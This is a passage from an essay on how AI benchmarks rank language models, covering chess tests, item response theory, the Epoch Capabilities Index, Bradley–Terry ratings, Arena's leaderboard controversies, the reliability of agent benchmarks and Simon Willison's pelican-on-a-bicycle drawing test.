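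Chess suggests that human data isn't necessary either. In LLM Chess, Kolasani and colleagues sorted games against a random mover by how they ended. Models without special reasoning training lost 71.9 percent of their games because they failed to follow the instructions, for instance by submitting an illegal move, and only 2.8 percent by checkmate. At this end of the scale, the benchmark was measuring something closer to the ability to follow a procedure than the ability to choose good moves. Human games would not have revealed this, since people who know the rules seldom lose this way.

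The bottom of the Lichess-based list should also be read with care. The list fixes the random mover's rating at 400, the lowest that Lichess allows, and sets no minimum for other players, so that the weakest models can still be told apart. Seventy entries rate below the random mover. The early GPT-3.5 Turbo is at minus 500, with 15 wins and 284 losses. It rates below the random mover, which always plays legally, because it often attempts illegal moves. According to the list, its first attempt at a move was legal only 47.8 percent of the time, and a second illegal attempt forfeits the game. If its second attempts were no better than its first, it would forfeit on more than a quarter of its turns.

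Researchers can also find out what a test measures by changing it. In LLM Chess, o4-mini at low effort scored 73.3 percent against an opponent that moved at random, with a draw counting as half a win. When Kolasani and colleagues put the board and the legal moves directly into the prompt, so that the model only had to submit a move, it scored 96.7 percent. Presumably its chess had not improved, and it had been losing points because it had to request that information. The same change raised the score of xAI's Grok 3 Mini from 61.7 to 71.7 percent. Compared with the standard rules, removing access to the list of legal moves lowered Grok 3 Mini's score to 36.7 percent but raised o4-mini's to 86.7 percent.

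They compared these two models under ten versions of the rules, and o4-mini was ahead every time, even though both models' performance depended heavily on the set-up. The gap between them varied from under 2 points to 50, though with 30 games per version some of that variation must be noise. This is only one pair, and pairs closer in strength would surely swap places more often.

None of this shows that chess measures reasoning in general. Kolasani and colleagues found a moderate correlation between chess results and LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, which is some evidence that the two draw on a common ability. The objection is right that calling what a test measures "reasoning" or "intelligence" requires support from outside the test. That support can come from people's results, but also from correlations with other tests, deliberate changes to the rules, and programs of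 known quality. For example, a chess test that ranks Stockfish above Dragon's weakest setting, and both above a random mover, has passed a basic check of what it measures, and no human needs to play for that check.

### Contests that a specialised program would win

The last objection is perhaps the most natural one for chess. A tournament for language models seems pointless when Stockfish is free, runs on a phone and plays better than any person or language model ever has.

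When Google launched Game Arena in August 2025, its *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* conceded that engines such as Stockfish "would beat every frontier model without a doubt". An announcement quoted in chess.com's *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* said the language models played "not very well atm". Google went ahead partly because other benchmarks have defects. A fixed set of questions eventually saturates, and a model may have seen the answers during training. Benchmarks that rely on human votes avoid both problems but reflect the voters' tastes. A game has a clear winner, and it gets harder as the opponents improve. Google also values the chance to read a model's account of its reasoning as it plays, and hopes that language models will eventually play better than anything that exists now.

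Most of these reasons don't depend on how well the models play, so Stockfish's superiority doesn't weaken them. The purpose was to compare models that people also use for writing, programming and research. Stockfish can't do any of that, so it isn't an alternative to them. Saplin made much the same point to a critical reader of his article. He wrote that he has no interest in whether a language model is a good chess player, and that "chess is merely a tool" for comparing models' reasoning and their ability to follow instructions. He has used the benchmark to check whether a model gets worse when engineers store its numbers less precisely to save memory, or behaves differently when another company's computers run it.

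Superior chess programs also make much of this testing possible. Dragon provides opponents of graded strength. Stockfish evaluates each move, and Kolasani and colleagues use those evaluations to count blunders. It also generates Epoch AI's puzzles and determines their answers. Few fields have a judge so much stronger than the systems being tested. A legal drafting benchmark, for example, has to rely on expensive experts who disagree with one another.

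The objection still has some force. If chess is merely a tool, the result matters only to the extent that it is evidence about something else, and the defender has to show that it is. Epoch AI accepts this. It rates the broader significance of chess as low, but keeps the puzzles because they plausibly test spatial reasoning and planning, cost little to run and are not saturated. Kelly, who works at Google DeepMind, is less cautious and treats the rise in chess ratings from the Gemini 2.5 generation to Gemini 3 as a demonstration of Game Arena's value for tracking progress. The rise demonstrates progress at chess, but does not by itself show that Gemini became better for its users' own work, and a company whose models top the table has an obvious interest in concluding that it did.

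The objection is decisive for someone who only wants to know the best move, since they should use an engine and can ignore the table of language models. But they will also want to know which engine to use, and comparing engines with people won't tell them. According to Chessdom, the Top Chess Engine Championship, the main event for such programs, requires an estimated rating of about 3000, and Stockfish has passed 3700. Engine lists rank these programs by their games against each other. Every program near the top would beat every person, so a match against a grandmaster wouldn't show which of two engines is stronger, just as it wouldn't show which of two language models is stronger if neither can beat a player who moves at random. Stockfish's developers decide whether to keep a change by playing the altered version against the current one over thousands of games. They have used these comparisons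 to improve a program that passed human level long ago, and would have learned nothing by checking after each change whether it could still beat a person.

The argument is right that a benchmark should bear on some decision or belief, and that a ranking of weak systems can't show whether any of them could take a person's place if it includes no player of known strength. But it also relies on the false premise that replacing people is all that matters. Without that premise, its conclusion holds only for someone deciding whether to replace a person.

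## What a test needs in order to rank systems

Stockfish's developers need thousands of games to compare two versions of their engine, because the versions are nearly equal in strength and a single game is weak evidence of which is better. Any test that ranks systems faces the same problem. It has to spread out the systems' scores, the gaps between scores have to be large compared with the effects of luck, and the systems have to compete under equal conditions. Fairly simple statistics can measure how well a test meets these requirements without using a human score.

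### Spread

A question helps to rank two systems only if one of them is more likely than the other to answer it correctly. Item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams, describes this with a curve for each question, or item. In its two-parameter form, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, P is 0.5. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply P rises as ability passes difficulty, and exp is the exponential function. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies this curve to whole benchmarks.

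As with whole benchmarks, the same difference in ability has less effect on the chance of success near the ends of the curve. On an item with a = 1 and b = 0, systems with abilities of 0 and 0.5 are 12 percentage points apart, while systems with abilities of 4 and 4.5 are only 0.7 points apart. The curve is symmetrical, so the gap is just as small between −4.5 and −4, where both systems nearly always fail.

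Luck also has less effect near the ceiling, because almost every answer is right, but its effect shrinks more slowly than the gap does. On a test of 500 such items, luck typically moves the gap between the two systems by about 3.1 points in the middle of the curve and 0.8 points near the ceiling. The 12-point gap is therefore about four times the typical error, while the 0.7-point gap is slightly smaller than the typical error. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A Benchmark Is a Sensor* recommends the item information curve, which testers use to show how precisely an item measures at each level of ability. For the formula above, the information is a²P(1 − P), which is 0.25 in the middle and 0.018 at an ability of 4. A tester would need about 14 items near the ceiling to learn as much as from one in the middle.

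System C scored 31 percent on the first invented test, far below people. An item that a system gets right 31 percent of the time still provides 86 percent of the information of an ideal item, while one that it gets right 98 percent of the time, as C did on the second test, provides only 8 percent. These figures assume that all the items are about equally hard. If instead 31 percent of the items were trivial and the rest impossible, every system would score 31 percent and the test could not rank them.

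The formula does not include human performance. An item can be ideal for ranking systems that succeed on it half the time, whether nine out of ten people get it right or no person has ever solved it.

### Joining tests of different difficulty

A single test can only rank systems within a limited range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the example of GPT-1 and GPT-2, which would both score zero on FrontierMath even though GPT-2 is much better. Similarly, o1 and o3 would both score near the maximum on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range by combining many benchmarks, 41 of them in mid-2026 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

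We can put benchmarks on a common scale by using models that have taken more than one of them. Suppose every benchmark has a slope of 1, and we set the difficulty of an easy benchmark at 0. Model X scores 88 percent on it, which puts X's ability at 2. X also scores 50 percent on a harder benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must be 2. Model Y takes only the harder one and scores 73 percent, which puts Y's ability at 3. Y is therefore one unit ahead of X and would score about 95 percent on the easy benchmark, which it never took.

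Real data don't fit together this neatly, so a computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The first version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores covered about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark, and the method estimates the rest. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current index uses only models' scores on benchmarks. One could add people as test-takers, but the index ranks models without them.

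The slopes show how differently two benchmarks can spread out the same models' scores. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, both have an estimated difficulty of 145.4.

| Model's index value | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI separates these three models better than WeirdML does because its slope is steeper, but it also stops distinguishing models sooner as they improve. A model goes from 20 to 80 percent on ARC-AGI by gaining about 13 index points, whereas the same rise on WeirdML takes about 35. The steep benchmark is better for comparing this month's leading models, while the shallow one is probably better for a test that should still work in two years. Epoch AI leaves out any model that has fewer than four scores between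 10 and 90 percent, since scores near the ends would hardly help to place it.

The formula uses only the difference between an ability and a difficulty, so adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. The scale therefore has no natural zero. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI says in its answers to readers' questions that absolute index values are "meaningless by themselves", but that comparisons between models are meaningful.

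Most of its weaknesses also have little to do with human performance. Some of the scores come from the models' developers, who may report only favorable results. Epoch AI tries to offset this with its own tests and independent leaderboards. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is probably too high, since so few models do well on them. A single number also can't show that a model is better at some tasks than others. In the original analysis, several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images.

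### Luck and paired comparisons

Suppose system A solves 31 percent of 500 items and system B solves 27 percent, so A leads by 20 items. Would A also lead on another 500 items of the same kind?

The standard error measures how much a score typically varies from one such set of items to another. For a proportion p on n items it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 2.1 points for A and 2.0 for B. If A and B had taken separate sets of items, their errors would be independent, and the standard error of the gap would be the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or 2.9 points. A common rule of thumb allows about two standard errors either way. The true gap could then be anything from B leading by nearly 2 points to A leading by nearly 10, so we couldn't say which system is better.

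But A and B took the same items, and that changes the calculation. Suppose their answers compare as follows.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 115 | 40 | 155 |
| A wrong | 20 | 325 | 345 |
| Total | 135 | 365 | 500 |

On 440 items the systems did equally well, and these items contribute nothing to the gap. The gap comes entirely from the 60 items that only one of them solved, 40 for A and 20 for B. The standard error of a paired comparison, which compares systems on the same items, is

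√(40 + 20 − (40 − 20)²/500)/500,

or 1.5 points. A's lead is now 2.6 standard errors, and the plausible range runs from about 1 to 7 points. We can see the same thing by treating the 60 items as coin tosses. A fair coin would give a split as uneven as 40 to 20 less than 2 percent of the time.

Pairing helps because the systems tend to fail on the same items. If their successes were independent, they would both solve about 42 items (31 percent of 27 percent of 500). In the table, they both solve 115. When a set contains many easy items, both scores go up and the difference barely changes. The covariance measures this shared movement in the formula for the variance of a difference, Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B). Two systems that took separate sets would need about 1,700 items each to reach the same precision.

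*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that a task's difficulty cancels out of a comparison only if the systems share the same tasks with the same weights. An advantage that one system has on particular tasks doesn't cancel out, so the 60 items still leave some uncertainty.

Pairing requires each system's result on every item. A buyer who has only two percentages from two companies' announcements has to use the larger standard error, and may not know whether both companies asked the questions the same way. Both calculations also assume that the items are independent. If the 500 items were 50 passages with ten questions each, a system that misinterpreted one passage would lose several items at once, and the true standard error would be larger than calculated.

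### Ratings from head-to-head votes

Many tasks have no answer key, such as writing a polite refusal or explaining a joke. A judge can still say which of two answers is better, and a statistical model can turn many such verdicts into a ranking. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each player i a positive strength πᵢ and assumes that the odds of i beating j are πᵢ to πⱼ, so that

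P(i beats j) = πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ).

If A's odds against B are 2 to 1 and B's odds against C are 3 to 1, then A's odds against C must be 6 to 1. A should beat C 86 percent of the time, even if no one has compared the two directly.

The Elo ratings used in chess put these strengths on a more convenient scale by writing πᵢ as 10 to the power Rᵢ/400, where Rᵢ is the player's rating. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by πᵢ then gives

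P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)).

This is the item response curve again, with the opponent's rating in place of the item's difficulty. A player who is 100 points ahead has a win probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64 percent, whether the ratings are 1,100 and 1,000 or 2,500 and 2,400. Adding a constant to every rating changes none of the predicted results, because the formula uses only the difference between ratings. Head-to-head results alone therefore cannot show whether the players are good, since a league of beginners and a league of grandmasters could produce identical tables.

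Elo and Bradley–Terry differ mainly in how they calculate ratings from results. An Elo system adjusts two players' ratings after each game, which suits people who improve over time. Bradley–Terry software uses all the results at once to find the ratings that make them most probable. This suits an AI model that doesn't change after release.

The calculation fails if one group of players always beats another. In Saplin's chess games, for example, Stockfish beat the random mover every time, so its rating from those games alone would be infinite. The players also need to be linked by games, directly or through common opponents. These limits correspond to the floor and ceiling of an ordinary test, since a contest whose result is certain shows only that the gap is large.

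### How Arena collects votes

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is the best-known leaderboard of this kind. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes its original design, a free website where anyone can ask a question and receive answers from two anonymous models. The visitor votes for the better answer, and the site then reveals the models' names. Visitors can also declare a tie or mark both answers as bad, according to an online guide also called *Chatbot Arena*. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count, and the site computes the ratings with the Bradley–Terry model and adjusts for the style of the answers.

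People are essential to this process, but as judges. They never write a competing answer, so the ratings include no human baseline.

On November 22, 2026, Arena's text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. By the Elo formula, a 7-point lead means voters would prefer Carbon in 51 percent of head-to-head comparisons. Carbon led the fifteenth-place model by 34 points, which corresponds to a 55 percent preference. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model with 1,305 points, should win about one vote in five against Carbon.

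It takes about 10,000 direct votes to tell a 51 percent win rate from 50 percent. If Arena had divided its votes evenly among all possible pairs, each pair would have had about 100 votes. The leaderboard can separate closely matched systems only because the Bradley–Terry model also uses their results against all the other systems.

Arena now publishes a rank spread next to each rank to show how uncertain the rank is. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own. Suppose X is rated 1,500 ± 10, Y 1,492 ± 10 and Z 1,470 ± 8. X and Y could each be first or second, while Z is certainly third. This method is rather cautious. If two independent ratings are 16 points apart and each has a 95 percent interval of ± 10, the intervals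 overlap and Arena would treat the models as tied. But the 95 percent interval for the difference is about 16 ± 14 points, which excludes zero, so the evidence favours the higher-rated model.

The site also has to correct for voters' biases. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in March 2026 it began converting a tenth of its ordinary chats into contests between two randomly chosen models, and in May it began counting these votes. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term to the Bradley–Terry calculation for each bias so that a model no longer gains from its position on the screen or its company's earlier turns, but this method can correct only for biases that somebody has noticed.

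### Private variants and the best of many tries

The most serious criticism of Arena is that companies compete on it under unequal conditions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million contests involving 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some companies could test many unreleased variants of a model on the site and publish a score for only one. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They say they began the study after noticing that Arena was showing one of Cohere's models to visitors unusually rarely.

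A company gains from submitting extra variants even if they are all equally good. Each rating contains some luck, so the highest of several ratings is, on average, higher than a single rating would be. To show this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted the same version of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B twice under different names. It received 1,052 points under one name and 1,069 under the other, with four models ranked in between. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

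Arena replied that the two ratings for the identical models had overlapping confidence intervals, so there was no evidence of different performance. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can choose which score to publish can exploit the noise. The uncertainty in each rating was about 11 points, so the ratings of two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. If Arena rated 27 identical copies with that much uncertainty, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average.

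Arena has a stronger case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues reported a simulated gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, while a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10. Arena objected that the result depends almost entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. Arena also argued that finding a company's best model is a legitimate use of a benchmark. This seems right when the variants really differ, because users benefit when a company tests 27 different models and releases the best one. The winning score also includes some luck, which is unfair, but new votes after release remove it.

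Even 11 points would matter at the top of the table, though, where only 7 points separated first place from second in November 2026. In its reply, Arena promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark such scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena labels any model it tested anonymously before release as preliminary until the model has enough new votes. Companies may still test several variants and withdraw them without publishing the scores, a practice Singh and colleagues wanted to prohibit.

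They also found that companies got very different amounts of data from the site. Google's models accounted for 19.2 percent of the data, OpenAI's for 20.4 percent, and 83 models with downloadable weights for 29.7 percent combined. Arena says that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that it reweights the votes so that unequal sampling doesn't bias the ratings. Reweighting addresses the sampling bias, but a company that sees more of the questions can also train on them. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different proportions of Arena data and compared their answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

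| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena pointed out that a language model had judged these answers, so the same training might not raise a score on the live site. But the experiment does show that a model can learn the style of the site's prompts, and presumably of the answers they call for, without getting better at an academic test.

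Another problem is that the questions change while old models drop out. The share of prompts in English fell from over 80 percent to nearly half between April 2023 and January 2025, and Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to visitors, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90 percent of the time on the first kind but only 20 percent on the second. The contests started with mostly the first kind and moved to the second. When D left halfway through, B kept the credit for its early wins and didn't have to compete with D on the later tasks, where D was stronger, and the final order of the models changed. Reweighting can't fix this, because it can only adjust votes that exist, and D has hardly any on the newer tasks. Arena has since created a public list of retired models,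 which is useful to readers, but comparing a model that left in 2024 with one that arrived in 2026 still requires assuming that voters would have ranked them similarly on both years' questions.

### How few votes decide first place

A leaderboard can also be fragile when everyone competes fairly. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of results whose removal would change the leader. Because checking every possible set would take far too long, they estimated how much each result contributes to the gap between two players, removed the most influential ones and recomputed the ratings to confirm that the order had changed. They applied this method to older public data from Arena and to several other contests.

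| Contest | Judge | Results removed to change the leader | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | the score | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | a language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Professional tennis | the score | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Two votes on Chatbot Arena determined which of two preview versions of GPT-4 ranked first and which ranked second. In both, one of these versions lost to a model ranked below fortieth. Such upsets have an unusually large influence because the Bradley–Terry model gives the favourite a high probability of winning, so a loss lowers its rating a good deal.

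Huang and colleagues looked for the most damaging pair of votes among more than a billion possible pairs, but removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. Basketball scores are reliable, yet removing 17 games out of more than a hundred thousand changes which team is first. When two competitors are nearly equal, very little evidence separates them, even if that evidence is good. The result suggests that these two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied, and that a company shouldn't advertise first place on such a margin. It doesn't show that the leaderboard fails to separate either of them from the fortieth model.

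Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. It also compares only six models, which were probably further apart. Expert judges can't be the whole explanation, because when a language model did the judging, it still took 40 of 2,400 results, or 1.7 percent, to change the leader.

Careless voting adds another kind of noise. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal replaced 10 percent of the votes in a public Arena dataset with random ones and tracked the ranks of three models. One rose five places, one fell five places, and the third kept its rank. Random votes pull every win rate towards 50 percent, which mostly narrows the gaps without favouring any model, so models that were already close can easily change places.

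### When more tasks do not help

The usual remedy for noise is a longer test, which reduces error from the chance selection of items but not from other sources. Hardy and colleagues studied this on leaderboards for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program that gives the model software tools and turns its output into actions. The main data covered 29,923 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds.

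The same benchmark scores can rank complete agents very reliably but be a poor guide to which model is best regardless of scaffold. A firm buying a complete agent wants to know the best combination of model and scaffold, while a researcher may want to know the best model. One study measured how reliably nine benchmarks rank each. Reliability here runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things being ranked. It was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete agents, and between 0.148 and 0.841 for models.

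The formula for models shows why extra tasks are of limited use. With n tasks and k scaffolds, the reliability is

V_M/(V_M + V_MT/n + V_MS/k + V_E/(nk)).

V_M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. V_MT measures how much the models' relative performance changes from task to task, V_MS how much it changes from scaffold to scaffold, and V_E the remaining noise. If a scaffold helps every model equally, its effect doesn't appear in the formula because it cancels out when models are compared, as the effect of an easy item does.

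For example, suppose V_M = 1, V_MT = 2, V_MS = 1 and V_E = 3.3. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability is 0.64. Infinitely many tasks would remove the terms with n but leave V_MS/k, so the reliability would rise only to 0.67. Keeping the 50 tasks but using four scaffolds would raise it to 0.77.

Hardy and colleagues found this pattern in the real data. Infinitely many tasks of the same kind would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents' use of websites and already has 300 tasks, reliability would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153. By contrast, spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raised the estimated reliability of a general ranking of models from about 0.44 to 0.75. The full evaluation cost more than $47,000, while running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a reliability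 of about 0.71.

The most important estimate, how much the choice of scaffold changes the order of the models, is rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. For Online-Mind2Web, the agreement between rankings under two different scaffolds was 0.151, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.577. But the argument about the formula doesn't depend on the exact figures. If every model on a leaderboard runs in the same scaffold, adding tasks cannot show whether the top model would still rank first in a different one.

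Hardy and colleagues also estimated how reliable the scores were and found them substantially less reliable than the ranking of the systems on every benchmark. A hard set of tasks or a clumsy scaffold can lower all the scores without changing the ranking.

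## An informal comparison: drawings of a pelican on a bicycle

Unlike Arena, which has nine million votes, the pelican test has one question, one judge and usually one answer from each model. In October 2024, Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, began giving new models the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics) is a text format that describes a picture as a list of shapes with positions, sizes and colours, so a model that only writes text can still draw. In *Pelicans on a bicycle*, Willison (2024) said he chose the prompt because he likes pelicans and was fairly sure that nobody had yet put such a file online, where a model might have learned from it.

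He started with 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. He put drawings by related models side by side, such as GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, or two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released four months apart, and left readers to judge by eye. One of the Claude drawings showed a bicycle made of two circles joined by a triangle, and a grey oval bird with a banana-shaped beak. The test had no scores or pass mark, and nobody had measured how well people do at it. Most people would probably do badly, since they would have to type the coordinates without seeing the picture.

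### Why critics call the test meaningless

Typing coordinates is an unnatural way to draw. An artist looks at each line before adding the next, while a model normally writes the whole file without seeing the drawing. Critics add that image generators can already produce a photorealistic pelican on a well-built bicycle, so a bad SVG shows little about what AI can do. In November 2025, a year into the test, Willison still described the best SVG drawings as "laughably awful" in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (Willison, 2025).

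These would be good objections to the claim that language models draw well, or as well as people, but they don't affect the claim that one model draws better than another. All the models have to use the same awkward format, and the judge only has to tell the results apart. That is fairly easy with this subject because a drawing can go wrong in so many visible ways. The bicycle's frame may be the wrong shape, the pelican may float above the saddle, or both its legs may be on the same side of the bicycle. One bad drawing can therefore have far fewer faults than another. A much easier task, such as drawing a red circle, wouldn't separate the models, because they would all get it right. Willison gave the difficulty of the task as one reason he still found the test useful.

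The objection about the format is partly valid if one company trains its models to write SVG and another doesn't. The format is then easier for the first company's models, so the comparison partly measures how much each company cares about SVG.

Other critics object to the judging. In June 2026, Willison wrote on the programmers' forum Hacker News that the pelican by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was a clear improvement on the one by Claude Opus 4.8. One reply called the test "completely useless", and another asked how anyone could objectively assess a good pelican on a bicycle. A third person answered that people are very good at judging pictures by eye. That is a fair answer when one drawing is much better, but for closer pairs the result depends on what the judge values, and Willison's criteria vary. He once preferred a drawing of a flamingo partly for a joke in its code that isn't visible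 in the picture. He also knows which model made each drawing. Hiding the models' names and using several judges would fix most of these problems without anyone having to define a good pelican.

### Its record as a ranking

Few people need a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, but the test became popular because models that drew better pelicans also seemed to be better at other things. Willison (2026) wrote in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* that the drawings had shown a "surprising correlation" with how good the models were for the first year, but that this connection was "mostly severed" by July 2026. He based this on his impressions of the drawings and the models, and did not calculate a correlation.

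In November 2025 there were signs that the best pelican no longer came from the best model. In a talk six months later, published as *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison (2026) recalled that the best model had changed five times that month. He thought Google's Gemini 3 had drawn the best pelican, but that most practitioners would agree Claude Opus 4.5 was the best model for the next couple of months.

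A clearer case came on 16 April 2026, when Alibaba released Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. That day, Willison (2026) ran a compressed, 21-gigabyte version of the Qwen model on his own laptop. It drew a bicycle with a correctly shaped frame, and Opus did not. On a second try, at its highest effort setting, Opus got the frame wrong in a different way. He then asked both models for a flamingo on a unicycle, one of the prompts he had kept secret in case a company trained a model to draw the pelican, and again preferred Qwen's drawing. He strongly doubted that the Qwen model was more useful than Opus, and concluded that the test was no longer even loosely connected to usefulness. By July he had another example, in which GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, drew a much better pelican than GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5.

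In each case, the comparison of the drawings was still correct. Willison pointed out that anyone who needed an SVG of a pelican on a bicycle that day should have chosen Qwen. But a better drawing no longer indicated a better model. He thinks the test's biggest limitation is that it doesn't test whether a model can use software tools reliably over a long conversation, which had become the most important ability in new models. A test can keep ranking models correctly on one skill while that skill becomes a smaller part of what people want from them.

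Willison now recommends against using pelicans to compare models, but he has found a narrower use for them. In *Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican* (Willison, 2026), he wrote in September that he learned most from comparing models of the same family, or one model at different effort settings. Three days later, he put drawings by OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra in a grid with those of the GPT-5.6 models. He reported in *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* (Willison, 2026) that Astra's drawing at its lowest setting cost under 10 cents and was better than any by GPT-5.6 Sol at any setting.

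Later posts allow a rough check against an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that combines results from many tests. The comparison of three Gemini 4 models below comes from Willison (2026), *163 posts tagged "pelican-riding-a-bicycle"*. The other comparisons come from an earlier version of the same archive, Willison (2026), *161 posts tagged "pelican-riding-a-bicycle"*.

| Models | Willison's opinion of the drawings | Index score |
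|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 and Mistral Large 3 | "good" and "terrible" | 38 and 9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen | Carbon best, Hydrogen worst | 60, 61 and 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon and Kimi K3.1 Pro | "excellent" and "pretty solid" | 53 and 55 |

The drawings and the index agree about the two Mistral models, which are far apart, and both put Hydrogen last among the three Gemini models. They disagree where the index scores differ by only one or two points, a gap that may not be real. This is more agreement than one would expect if the drawings no longer had any connection to ability. But all the clear agreements are between models from the same company, and the worst failures, such as Qwen's win over Opus, were in comparisons across companies.

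Effort settings complicate comparisons even between models in the same family. At its "high" setting, Hydrogen drew a plain pelican for 4 cents. At "xhigh", it drew one that Willison considered competitive with Neon's, but used about six times as many tokens (the units of text that models read and write). Anyone who claims that Neon draws better than Hydrogen therefore has to specify the settings or the cost of the drawings.

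### How many drawings a comparison needs

A model asked twice for a pelican will draw two different pelicans, so Qwen's win in April might have been partly luck. Suppose model A is better than model B, meaning that a judge shown a new drawing from each would prefer A's 70 percent of the time. Comparing only one pair would then put them in the wrong order 30 percent of the time.

Suppose the judge compares five pairs instead, all with fresh drawings, and declares whichever model wins the majority to be better. The order is wrong if B wins three, four or five of them. The probability of this is

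10(0.3)³(0.7)² + 5(0.3)⁴(0.7) + (0.3)⁵ = 0.1323 + 0.0284 + 0.0024 = 0.1631,

or about 16 percent. The numbers 10, 5 and 1 (the last left unwritten) count the ways of choosing which pairs B wins. The same calculation works for any odd number of pairs.

| Pairs compared | Wrong order if A wins 70% of pairs | Wrong order if A wins 55% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 45% |
| 5 | 16% | 41% |
| 21 | 3% | 32% |

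In the first case, 21 pairs are enough for a fairly reliable verdict. In the second, the judge would need about 350 pairs to reduce the error to 3 percent. As with Elo ratings, only the odds of one model beating the other matter, not how good their drawings are.

If Opus 4.7 drew the better picture 70 percent of the time, it would still lose both a pelican contest and a flamingo contest 9 percent of the time. Willison gave Opus a second attempt at the pelican, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation. But his archive has more than 160 posts, so a few surprising results are to be expected, and those are the ones that get publicity.

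Luck is much less likely to explain the difference between Astra and Sol, because Willison had drawings from both at several settings. If the two models drew equally well, all five of Astra's drawings would be better than all five of Sol's only 1 time in 252. The settings aren't true repeats, since more effort may produce a better drawing, but this is still much stronger evidence than a single pair.

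Judging the drawings more times can't make up for having too few drawings from each model. In his 2025 talk *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, Willison ranked about 30 pelicans by having a small OpenAI model judge about 500 pairings, which cost 18 cents. This gives a good estimate of which drawings that judge prefers, but it doesn't show whether a model usually draws that well, because the same drawing represents the model in every comparison.

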